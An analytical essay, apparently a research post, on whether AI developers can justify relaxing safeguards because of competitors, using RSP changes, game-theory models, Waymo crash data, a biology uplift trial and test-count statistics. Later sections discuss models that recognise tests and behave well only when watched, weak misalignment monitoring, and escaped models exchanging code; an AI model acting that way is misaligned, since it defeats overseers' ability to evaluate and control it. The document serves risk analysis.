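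Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, lists the commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which could replace the company's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
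| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those rivals' safety, delaying if necessary |
| It has strong evidence that a rival uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is when a company is most likely to want to relax its safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to pause.

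Anthropic has also shifted the burden of proof. It used to need evidence about its rivals before it could lower its safeguards, but now it has to delay only if it has evidence about them. It expects to lack this evidence often, so uncertainty now tends to favour going ahead.

### The companies' reasons

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

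Anthropic (2026) adds in its announcement of the change that it may be impossible for one company to meet the strictest standards. The research organisation RAND describes a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and says nobody can currently achieve it.

Explaining the rewrite he led, Holden Karnofsky says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he never meant such policies to make responsible companies slow down alone. He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can't show that its model is safe but can't convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic added stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue that the risk of its models helping people make weapons was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused in these circumstances would mostly look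 as if it was raising a false alarm.

He thinks rigid promises can also do damage, because staff may satisfy the wording of a requirement they consider unreasonable while ignoring its purpose. Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

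These are good objections to a promise that nobody expects a company to keep. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer the more honest policy. But a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They don't expect the same effect from a published report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends releasing the model anyway.

OpenAI may also change its clause. In August 2026 it said it would revise its framework, after its models attacked Hugging Face and it found early signs that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes this as rewriting the company's main security document. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), doesn't mention competitors' safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for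 frontier AI training* says the company was still working on a framework for its new practices in late September. It doesn't appear to have published a replacement since, so the 2025 clause presumably still applies.

OpenAI's conduct that summer was stricter than the clause requires. It paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. It cited its own models' behaviour as the reason and didn't wait for its rivals to take similar steps.

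### What a company would have to verify

According to GovAI, a company that wants to relax a safeguard because of a competitor has to establish that the competitor's model has the dangerous capability, that the model's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would leave the total risk much the same. If the company were 80 per cent confident of each condition, given that the ones before it held, the chance that all three were true would be only about 51 per cent.

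Companies struggle to answer the capability question even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, it still hadn't determined whether the model needed them. A competitor's published results may be incomplete or exaggerated, and outsiders may not see all of its safeguards. GovAI warns that a company under commercial pressure may overrate its own safety measures and underrate everyone else's. None of the frameworks explains how a company would deal with these problems.

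Even a correct comparison doesn't show that total risk will stay the same. For some harms, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of suicide, the damage grows with the number of people using unsafe models. Suppose a careless company has 10 million users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them each year. A careful one has 90 million users and harms one in a million. Together they harm 190 people a year. If the careful company lowered its safeguards to its rival's level, the total would rise to 1,000 a year.

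The companies' argument is stronger when the attacker is determined and needs only one unsafe model. But GovAI points out that the attacker may not know which model is unsafe, or may find it difficult to switch. Two models may also be more useful together than either is alone. A company with a well-known product could therefore make attacks more likely by relaxing its safeguards, even if a lesser-known model was already just as dangerous.

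Relaxing safeguards is hardest to justify when the risk is loss of control. If each unsafe model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping its developer's control, and the chances are independent, a second such model almost doubles the total risk. Escaped models could also make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

Some courts might reject the companies' reasoning too. GovAI compares the companies to the owners of five asbestos mines who all fail to protect the same worker. Exposure at any two of the mines is enough to cause a fatal cancer, so each owner could truthfully say that their own precautions would have made no difference. In some jurisdictions, all five would still be liable.

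### How standards erode

If one company abandons a safeguard and others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage, standards across the industry can fall to those of the least responsible developer.

Safety standards can also fall gradually. Suppose companies consider a 5 per cent increase in total risk too small to matter. If together they make ten such decisions, each adding 5 per cent to the level left by the previous one, the risk rises by 63 per cent. After twenty, it is more than two and a half times the original level. Every company could defend its own decision, but no one would have approved the overall increase.

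Companies could prevent this gradual increase by measuring risk against the AI models available on a fixed date instead of those competitors currently sell. Anthropic suggests a similar baseline in one case. To decide whether a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, it suggests comparing the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a competitor's careless release can't make the next company's model look harmless.

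### Two companies facing the same choice

The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal analysed this kind of problem in *Interdependent Security* (2003). In one of their examples, an airline checks its own passengers' bags but also carries bags transferred from other airlines. If the other airlines are careless, its own checks protect it less, because a transferred bag may contain a bomb.

Suppose two AI companies each have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would cost each of them 100. The chances are independent, and a second disaster would add nothing to the loss. Either company can eliminate its own risk by paying 18. The table shows a company's expected cost.

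| | Other company protected | Other company unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for protection | 18 | 38 |
| Doesn't pay | 20 | 36 |

Protection costs each company 18. It is worth buying when the other company is protected, because it then saves 20. If the other company is unprotected, buying protection only reduces the expected loss from 36 to 20, a saving of 16, which is less than the price. Each company therefore does best by copying the other, and there are two stable outcomes. Either both companies pay 18, or both go without protection at an expected cost of 36 each. Neither company is making a mistake in the second outcome, because buying protection alone would raise its expected cost to 38.

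This is the earlier formula for independent risks, D(1 − b), multiplied by the loss of 100. Here D is 0.2, and b is 0 or 0.2. But the other company now chooses b, and its choice depends on what it expects the first company to do.

A false belief can produce the worse outcome. If a company thinks there is a probability q that the other is unprotected, it expects protection to save 20 − 4q. It will drop its protection once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be unprotected. The other company then has a good reason to do the same, which makes the belief true. The errors that GovAI worries about are therefore more serious, because a company that underestimates a competitor's safeguards could cause the competitor to give them up.

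The price of protection determines what would help. If it costs less than 16, each company protects itself whatever the other does. Between 16 and 20, each will protect itself if it trusts the other to do the same, so announcements and inspections may be enough. Between 20 and 36, both would be better off if both paid, but each would save money by cheating. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and companies usually need an enforceable agreement or a law to escape it.

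Anthropic describes its situation as a collective action problem, but Karnofsky doesn't think it fits a prisoner's dilemma. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as a chance to overtake them. If those companies wouldn't want restraint even when everyone else accepted it, they would gain nothing from an agreement, and governments would have to impose one.

The game also assumes that each company counts only its own losses. Even when one company is unprotected, protecting the other saves each of them 16, or 32 in total, which is well above the price. A company that really aims to minimise total harm would therefore buy protection.

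If protection is cheap enough, one careless rival does less to weaken a company's incentive to protect itself when there are more companies. The next table shows what a company saves by protecting itself when there are five.

| Other companies unprotected | Saving |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 8.2 |

If none of the five companies buys protection, each expects to lose about 67. When protection costs 18, one unprotected company is enough to deter all the others from buying it. When it costs 15, a company will still buy it if one rival is unprotected, but not if two are. At that price, a law requiring any three companies to buy protection would persuade the other two to follow, but a law covering only two would leave the rest unprotected. Heal and Kunreuther call this tipping, and it means that regulators may be able to change an industry without reaching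 every company in it.

Companies respond in the opposite way when their safeguards back each other up. Suppose two companies each run one protection, and a disaster happens only if both fail. Each protection independently fails 20 per cent of the time without extra spending, and the loss is again 100. Fixing one protection saves an expected 4 if the other has not been fixed, and nothing if it has. If a fix costs 3, exactly one company pays for it. If that company stopped paying, the other would have a reason to start.

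A developer that dropped its filter might therefore prompt laboratory suppliers to check orders more carefully. But suppliers would have to know about the change and have time to react, so a developer that relied on these extra checks would have to tell them in advance.

### How much caution a leader can afford

A company that is ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead to be more careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models how much of the lead it would use this way. In the model, two teams are building a powerful AI, and the first to finish wins. Each team chooses a safety level s, the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster, but a higher s slows its work.

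Let L be the leader's advantage, measured so that a lead of 1 would allow it to take every precaution and still finish first. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it dislikes losing. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − L. That is worth doing only if s − L is greater than s(1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore be as careful as

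s = L/e

up to a maximum of 1. If it is any more careful, the follower will cut corners to overtake it. The table assumes that full precautions would take a year.

| Leader's advantage | Safety if losing is as bad as disaster (e = 1) | Half as bad (e = 0.5) | A quarter as bad (e = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 months | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 6 months | 50% | 100% | 100% |

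In this model, halving rivals' fear of losing (e) has the same effect on safety as doubling the leader's lead (L). A leader could therefore be more careful if it promised to share the benefits of its AI, but describing the race as a fight for survival would encourage its rivals to take more risks.

The paper also finds that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's progress. This complicates GovAI's point about verification, because companies need to know about one another's safeguards to avoid relaxing their own by mistake. An inspector could report on safeguards without revealing how advanced each company's models are.

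A company may also argue that it should relax a safeguard to stay ahead because it is more careful than its rivals. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager examined a related claim using a model in which developers divide their spending between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. Subsidizing a developer usually makes everyone safer if it is much more concerned about safety than its competitors, but often makes a disaster more likely if it is only somewhat more concerned. These results come from computer calculations with chosen values, not from data about companies, but they suggest that being slightly more responsible than a rival is a weak reason for needing to beat it.

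### When the leader pauses

How long a leader can safely pause depends on how its rivals react. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leading company's model has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each extra month of work lowers that by 2 percentage points. A rival is three months behind, and its model would have a 40 per cent chance. Assume also that the overall risk is that of whichever model launches first.

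| Rival's response to each month of the pause | Longest pause before the rival catches up | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up by half a month | 2 months | 16% |
| None | 3 months | 14% |
| Slows down by half a month | 6 months | 8% |

Even if the rival speeds up, a short pause is better than none. If the rival matched the whole pause, the leader could wait as long as the work was useful. Otherwise, a leader that waits too long lets the rival launch first, at a risk of 40 per cent.

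A leader will seldom know exactly how far ahead it is. If its lead is equally likely to be any length from two to six months, and the rival does not respond to a pause, a two-month pause would reduce the risk to 16 per cent. A three-month pause would raise it to 20.5 per cent, slightly more than with no pause, because the rival would have a one-in-four chance of overtaking the leader. The leader should therefore pause for the length of lead it is sure it has.

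On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei considers a delay of at least six weeks substantial, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. On these figures, a six-week delay might let an American competitor catch up with Anthropic, but not a Chinese one.

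UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders responded within hours. They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, which is not the same as delaying their own next model. It is too early to tell whether any competitor will slow down or try to take advantage.

### Whether rivals copy safeguards

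There is some evidence that companies copy each other's safety measures. Within months of Anthropic's first safety framework in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed in all. Anthropic says some have also added filters similar to its own against biological weapons.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei on how a company's safety practices can spread to its rivals through hiring. Amodei asks new recruits who came because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this works but answers that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safeguards. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place in the race.

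Companies may copy exceptions too. Anthropic broadened its clause about competitors in October 2024, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI published frameworks that compared their models with others between February and April 2025. The timing doesn't prove they were following Anthropic, since they all faced the same competition. But Williams and Freund fear that others will use the 2026 change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced alongside it.

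If a safeguard raises the competing risk, copying can offset any of that rise. The table shows how much this matters for the company in the earlier example at a competing risk of 0.5.

| Effect of the safeguard on the competing risk | Change in total risk |
|---|---|
| Raises it by 10 per cent | +1.75 points |
| Raises it by 5 per cent | −0.4 points |
| No effect | −2.5 points |
| Lowers it by 5 per cent | −4.6 points |

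The safeguard stops being worthwhile when it raises the competing risk by about 6 per cent. If a delay let careless rivals raise the risk by 10 per cent, but also led others to adopt safeguards that lowered it by 5 per cent, the company should still delay. An estimate that counts only the rivals who would rush ahead is therefore biased towards withholding the safeguard.

### When developers spend extra safety on speed

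A developer can also undo a safeguard's benefit by taking more risks in response to it. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, an effect called risk compensation. The economist Philip Trammell applies the idea to AI in his notes on the subject. For example, training with human feedback makes a model more reliable, which may make its developer comfortable releasing a more capable and more dangerous one. Trammell points out that this can happen even when a developer has no competitors.

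Suppose a developer chooses how capable a system to release. More capability, C, brings more benefit, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. It also brings more danger, at a rate of h per unit. If the benefit is 1 − e^(−C) and the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−hC), the developer's expected benefit is

(1 − e^(−C)) × e^(−hC)

which is greatest when C = ln((1 + h)/h). A better safeguard reduces h, and the developer responds by choosing a larger C.

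| Danger per unit, h | Capability chosen | Risk of disaster | Risk if capability had stayed at 1.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.79 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 2.40 | 21% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 3.04 | 14% | 9% |

When the safeguard halves the danger from 0.2 to 0.1, the developer undoes more than a third of the improvement by releasing a more capable system. If the benefit kept growing in proportion to capability, the developer would undo all of it. The best choice would then be C = 1/h, and the risk would be 63 per cent however good the safeguard was.

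Binder's model of when to launch a superintelligence gives a similar result, because the acceptable risk at launch doesn't depend on the starting risk. Suppose research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year and the background danger is 1 per cent a year. A one-off safeguard that cuts the starting risk from 20 to 15 per cent then shortens the best wait from 7.9 years to 5.0, but the risk at launch stays at 9.1 per cent. The shorter wait still raises the overall chance of success from 84 to 86.5 per cent. Faster research, however, lowers the risk at launch.

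Risk compensation can make a safeguard look less worthwhile in the total-risk calculation. If the company in the earlier example took extra risks that cancelled half of the 5-point reduction from its delay, the delay would increase total risk whenever the competing risk was above 0.23, instead of 0.37. But the company controls whether it takes those extra risks. Before adding the safeguard, it could commit to the capability and permissions of the model it planned to release, and require a separate decision to go beyond them. A company can't reasonably drop a safeguard because it would respond to the added safety by taking more risks.

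## How well the competing risks can be measured

A company controls how much risk it takes, but it has to estimate the risks others create. This is fairly easy for driverless cars, because the competing risk is human driving and American police record almost six million crashes a year. It is harder for AI takeover, because there are no recorded cases. A company that wants to drop a safeguard because other risks are larger may therefore have strong evidence in one field and almost none in another.

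### Driverless cars on city streets

Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis in several American cities, has compared its crashes over 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, up to June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 crashes causing injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82 per cent fewer. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

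Police don't hear about every crash, so Waymo raises the human figure on the assumption that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74 per cent, so the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were badly wrong.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made their own comparison, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 81 per cent for injury crashes and by 68 per cent for all crashes serious enough that a driver would normally report them to the police. The second figure varied a lot between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4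 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was fairly small. Other driverless car companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

Driverless cars injure fewer people partly because they are often empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all the companies. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, 28 per cent injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbags inflate even in empty cars, and that crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82 per cent. This is good evidence that its cars avoid serious crashes and don't just carry fewer people.

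A lower crash rate doesn't guarantee fewer injuries overall. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, although the rate per mile was falling. The effect on total risk depends on how people would otherwise have travelled. Waymo cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human driving they replace. If the rest of Waymo's miles replace nothing dangerous, Waymo reduces total injury crashes as long as more than about 18 per cent of its miles (0.67/3.77) replace human driving, which seems very likely for a taxi service.

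Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. At the average American rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. Past results may also be a poor guide to how newer cars will perform. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says Waymo's software changes too often for firm conclusions.

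In 2017, the RAND study *The Enemy of Good* argued for deploying self-driving cars early. As Waymo summarises it, releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo's cars are already much safer than human drivers on city streets. But the company leaves freeways out of its comparison with human drivers, saying it hasn't yet driven enough miles on them.

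### California's freeway ban

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways.

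Nobody was hurt in the construction zone incidents, but the California DMV had reason to doubt that Waymo could fix the problem quickly. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that similar incidents in the spring had already led the company to pause freeway rides and recall nearly 3,900 cars. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a later recall notice that lists 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None caused an injury, but 11 incidents are too few to show that injuries are rare. Even if almost one in four such incidents injured someone, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing 11 in a row without an injury.

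The freeway ban is a safeguard, and the competing risk comes from how riders travel instead. Some will stay with Waymo, which now sends its cars along ordinary streets. Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* notes that this could make trips across a city or to the airport much longer. Others may switch to a human driver from Uber or Lyft. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* expects the ban to affect how Waymo compares with those services on cost.

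*From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo researchers, estimates that human drivers on freeways have between 0.7 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 2.4 in Atlanta. The following table shows how many injury crashes to expect in the driving that replaces each million miles of banned freeway driving. It assumes a rate of 1.5 for human drivers on freeways and uses Waymo's rate of 0.67 for ordinary streets.

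| Riders who switch to human drivers on the freeway | Street route equally long | Street route a fifth longer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Half | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| All | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The ban reduces injury crashes only if Waymo's rate on freeways is higher than the figure in the table. Waymo hasn't published that rate. If it had driven two million freeway miles without an injury crash, we could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1.5 per million miles. To be equally confident that it was below 0.67, we would need about four and a half million miles without one.

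The severity of the crashes matters too. Scanlon and colleagues report that the national death rate per mile is 2.7 times higher on ordinary streets than on freeways, so moving traffic off freeways could lead to more deaths. But a car that enters a construction zone at speed could kill several workers at once who never chose to ride in it.

The department therefore had good evidence of a dangerous fault, but nobody has shown whether the ban will prevent more injuries than it causes. The department could learn much of what it needs to know by asking Waymo for its freeway mileage and crashes, and by surveying riders about how they now travel. Meanwhile, the ban gives Waymo a strong reason to fix the fault, and the company can keep testing on freeways outside California with a specialist at the wheel.

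### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Researchers can measure how much AI helps people with the laboratory work needed for a biological attack, though they can't count AI-assisted attacks as they count car crashes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind, with 153 participants who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

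The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, without instructions or a list of materials, on five tasks that represented stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
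| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, which they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

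Only nine people finished the central tasks, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It would have needed 250 to 300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 per cent completion rate. The results do make a tenfold improvement for beginners very unlikely, at least with that summer's models.

Later models could help much more. Participants often failed at one stage because the AI gave them incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and better models may not make these mistakes. People are also learning to use AI more effectively. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 more than a year after the experiment ended, so the company would need a new trial to claim that the model gives beginners little help. Such trials take months to run and analyse, and companies may release another generation of models in that time.

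Even a perfect trial would measure only part of the risk. A developer would also need to know how many people want to carry out an attack, how many of them are beginners, and what else stops them. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, the extra danger could be tiny or substantial, depending on how many people try.

The trial also can't show whether one company's filter is pointless because other companies' models are available. Participants in the AI group could use models from all three companies, so the results don't separate what each contributed. To find out, researchers would need to assess the rivals' safeguards, which is difficult, and compare a group using only the rivals' models with a group that also had the company's own model, unfiltered. Any difference between the groups would directly measure that model's marginal risk for the tasks in the trial.

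### A low risk that tests might miss

Misalignment is even harder to measure, because the system may behave differently when it matters than it does under test. Anthropic judged the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment to be low as of July 2026. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

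METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

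METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement, because if the models are safe because they can't do enough damage, the case for safety weakens as models become more capable. A developer couldn't use this review to argue that misalignment will remain a small risk compared with misuse or rivals' systems, or that it can therefore drop its monitoring.

METR's doubt about detection also makes the result less reassuring. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company starts with even odds that its risk is high, and that its methods correctly identify a low risk 90 per cent of the time. If they miss a high risk 10 per cent of the time, a finding of "low" raises the chance that the risk is low from 50 to 90 per cent. If they miss a high risk 60 per cent of the time, that chance rises only to 60 per cent.

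### How many clean tests are enough

The same reasoning can show how many tests a model must pass before its developer can reasonably call it safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares an unsafe model, which responds harmfully to a fraction p of requests, with an acceptable one that does so half as often. If the model gives no harmful response in n independent tests, the odds that it is the unsafe one become

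new odds = old odds × ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

The developer then has to decide how low these odds must be. Let L, the loss ratio, be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from unnecessarily delaying an acceptable one. Releasing is the better choice once the odds are no higher than 1/L. A developer that starts from even odds needs the following numbers of tests, all without a harmful response.

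| Harm rate of the unsafe model | L = 100 | L = 10 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 458 | 138 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 4,602 | 1,386 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 46,049 | 13,862 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. At L = 100, that is enough to test for a harm that occurs once in 100 requests, but far too few for the rarer harms. One widely used set has 520 questions. When testing for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a clean result on a set that size would lower the chance that the model is unsafe only from 50 to about 44 per cent.

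Large competing risks make delay more harmful, which lowers L, the ratio of the harm from releasing an unsafe model to the harm from an unnecessary delay. The number of tests needed depends on the logarithm of L, so it falls more slowly than L does. If other dangers made delay ten times as harmful, L would fall from 100 to 10, but the developer would still need half as many tests. A rough estimate of the competing risks may therefore be enough to decide how much testing to do. If the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, the required number falls to zero only when an unnecessary delay is as harmful as releasing an unsafe model.

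These tests would be harder to pass than they appear in the table. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the acceptable model responds harmfully once in 2,000 requests, so it has only about a 1 per cent chance of getting through 9,204 tests without a harmful response. A developer that required no harmful responses would reject nearly every model that just met Kaur's definition of acceptable. Allowing a few failures and running more tests would be better, as would aiming for a much safer model.

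The figures also hold only if the tests are independent, but test sets often contain many versions of the same question. If the questions come in groups of 25 and the results within each group are slightly correlated, Kaur's rough correction multiplies the number of tests the developer needs by 3.4, from 9,204 to about 31,000.

More tests may not help at all in measuring the risk of misalignment. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that its model is unsafe, and an unsafe model has an even chance of recognising every test and behaving perfectly. The developer could then never lower its estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe below one in three, however many tests it ran.

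A more thorough test can help when the model doesn't recognise it as a test. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of experts keeps adapting its attack to the model's answers. If the team would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models but only 10 per cent of acceptable ones, three independent failed attempts provide more evidence that a model is acceptable than 9,204 ordinary tests. But to measure the team's success rate against unsafe models, the developer needs a model it knows is unsafe, and Kaur notes that companies almost never publish such rates.

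### Which claims the evidence supports

On ordinary streets in the cities where Waymo operates, human driving is clearly more dangerous than Waymo's. A regulator that removed Waymo's cars until they were perfect would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. Nobody can yet make the same claim about freeways, even though driverless cars are by far the best-measured of these cases.

In late 2025, a company could have argued that its biology filters made only a modest difference to what beginners could achieve in a laboratory. But the trial doesn't support dropping those filters for trained biologists, who may make better use of an AI's advice, or dropping them from the models of late 2026.

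If a competitor released a copy of a developer's model without its filters, the copy would clearly be easier to misuse, but this would not show that the developer's delay had increased the danger from rivals. No test of a model can measure the effect of the delay, because it depends on how other companies behave.

Researchers could start to measure the competing risk by watching what rivals do when a company actually delays. They could study Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run from November 2026 to January. They would need to know what its competitors had planned beforehand, so the most useful evidence would be release schedules those companies had given to an independent body before Anthropic announced the delay.

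## A deployment decision worked through under uncertainty

A developer usually has to choose before anyone has measured the competing risk. It can still work out which choice is better on average, and how much its estimates would have to change to reverse that answer.

### Two experts who disagree

In the earlier example, a delay cuts the risk from a company's own model from 20 to 15 per cent but raises the competing risk, b, by a tenth of its level. The company should therefore delay only if b is below about 0.37. Suppose one expert puts b at 0.1, another puts it at 0.6, and the company finds them equally convincing.

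With the company's values, the net gain from delaying simplifies to 0.05 − 0.135b.

If b is 0.1: 0.05 − 0.0135 = 0.0365

If b is 0.6: 0.05 − 0.081 = −0.031

Average: (0.0365 − 0.031) / 2 = 0.00275

The delay lowers total risk by a little over a quarter of a percentage point on average, so the company should delay. It doesn't need exact odds to decide this. If it gives the higher estimate probability p, the average reduction in risk is 0.0365 − 0.0675p, which is positive as long as p is below about 54 per cent.

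The next table changes one number at a time. As before, D is the cut in the target risk and k is the fraction by which the delay raises the competing risk. The last column shows how much the company could gain on average by learning the true value of b before choosing.

| Change to the example | Average net gain in points | Better choice | Gain from learning b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.28 | Delay | 1.55 |
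| k = 0.02 | +2.66 | Delay | 0 |
| k = 0.05 | +1.76 | Delay | 0.28 |
| k = 0.15 | −1.21 | Release | 1.61 |
| D = 0.04 | −0.34 | Release | 1.38 |
| D = 0.06 | +0.89 | Delay | 1.38 |
| 25% chance that b is 0.6 | +1.96 | Delay | 0.78 |
| 75% chance that b is 0.6 | −1.41 | Release | 0.91 |

Raising k from 0.1 to 0.11 would reverse the original answer, and so would lowering D from 5 points to 4.5. Nobody can estimate either quantity that precisely, so the company should conclude that delaying and releasing are about equally good on average, and look for an option better than both.

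The company should also check whether k and b rise together, since careless rivals may be both more dangerous and quicker to exploit a delay. If k is 0.05 when b is 0.1 and 0.15 when b is 0.6, the average k is still 0.1, but the average net gain falls from +0.28 points to −0.79. The company would therefore get the wrong answer if it put its average estimate of each quantity into the formula.

### Paying to find out

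If the company could learn b first, it would delay when b was 0.1 and release at once when b was 0.6. It would gain 0.0365 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 0.01825. If it chooses correctly without knowing b, it can expect to gain 0.00275. The value of information is the difference, 0.0155 or 1.55 points, which is more than five times the gain without it.

A real study would sometimes be wrong. If it identified the true level 80 per cent of the time, it would be worth about 0.88 points. If it was right less than 54 per cent of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the company would delay regardless of the result.

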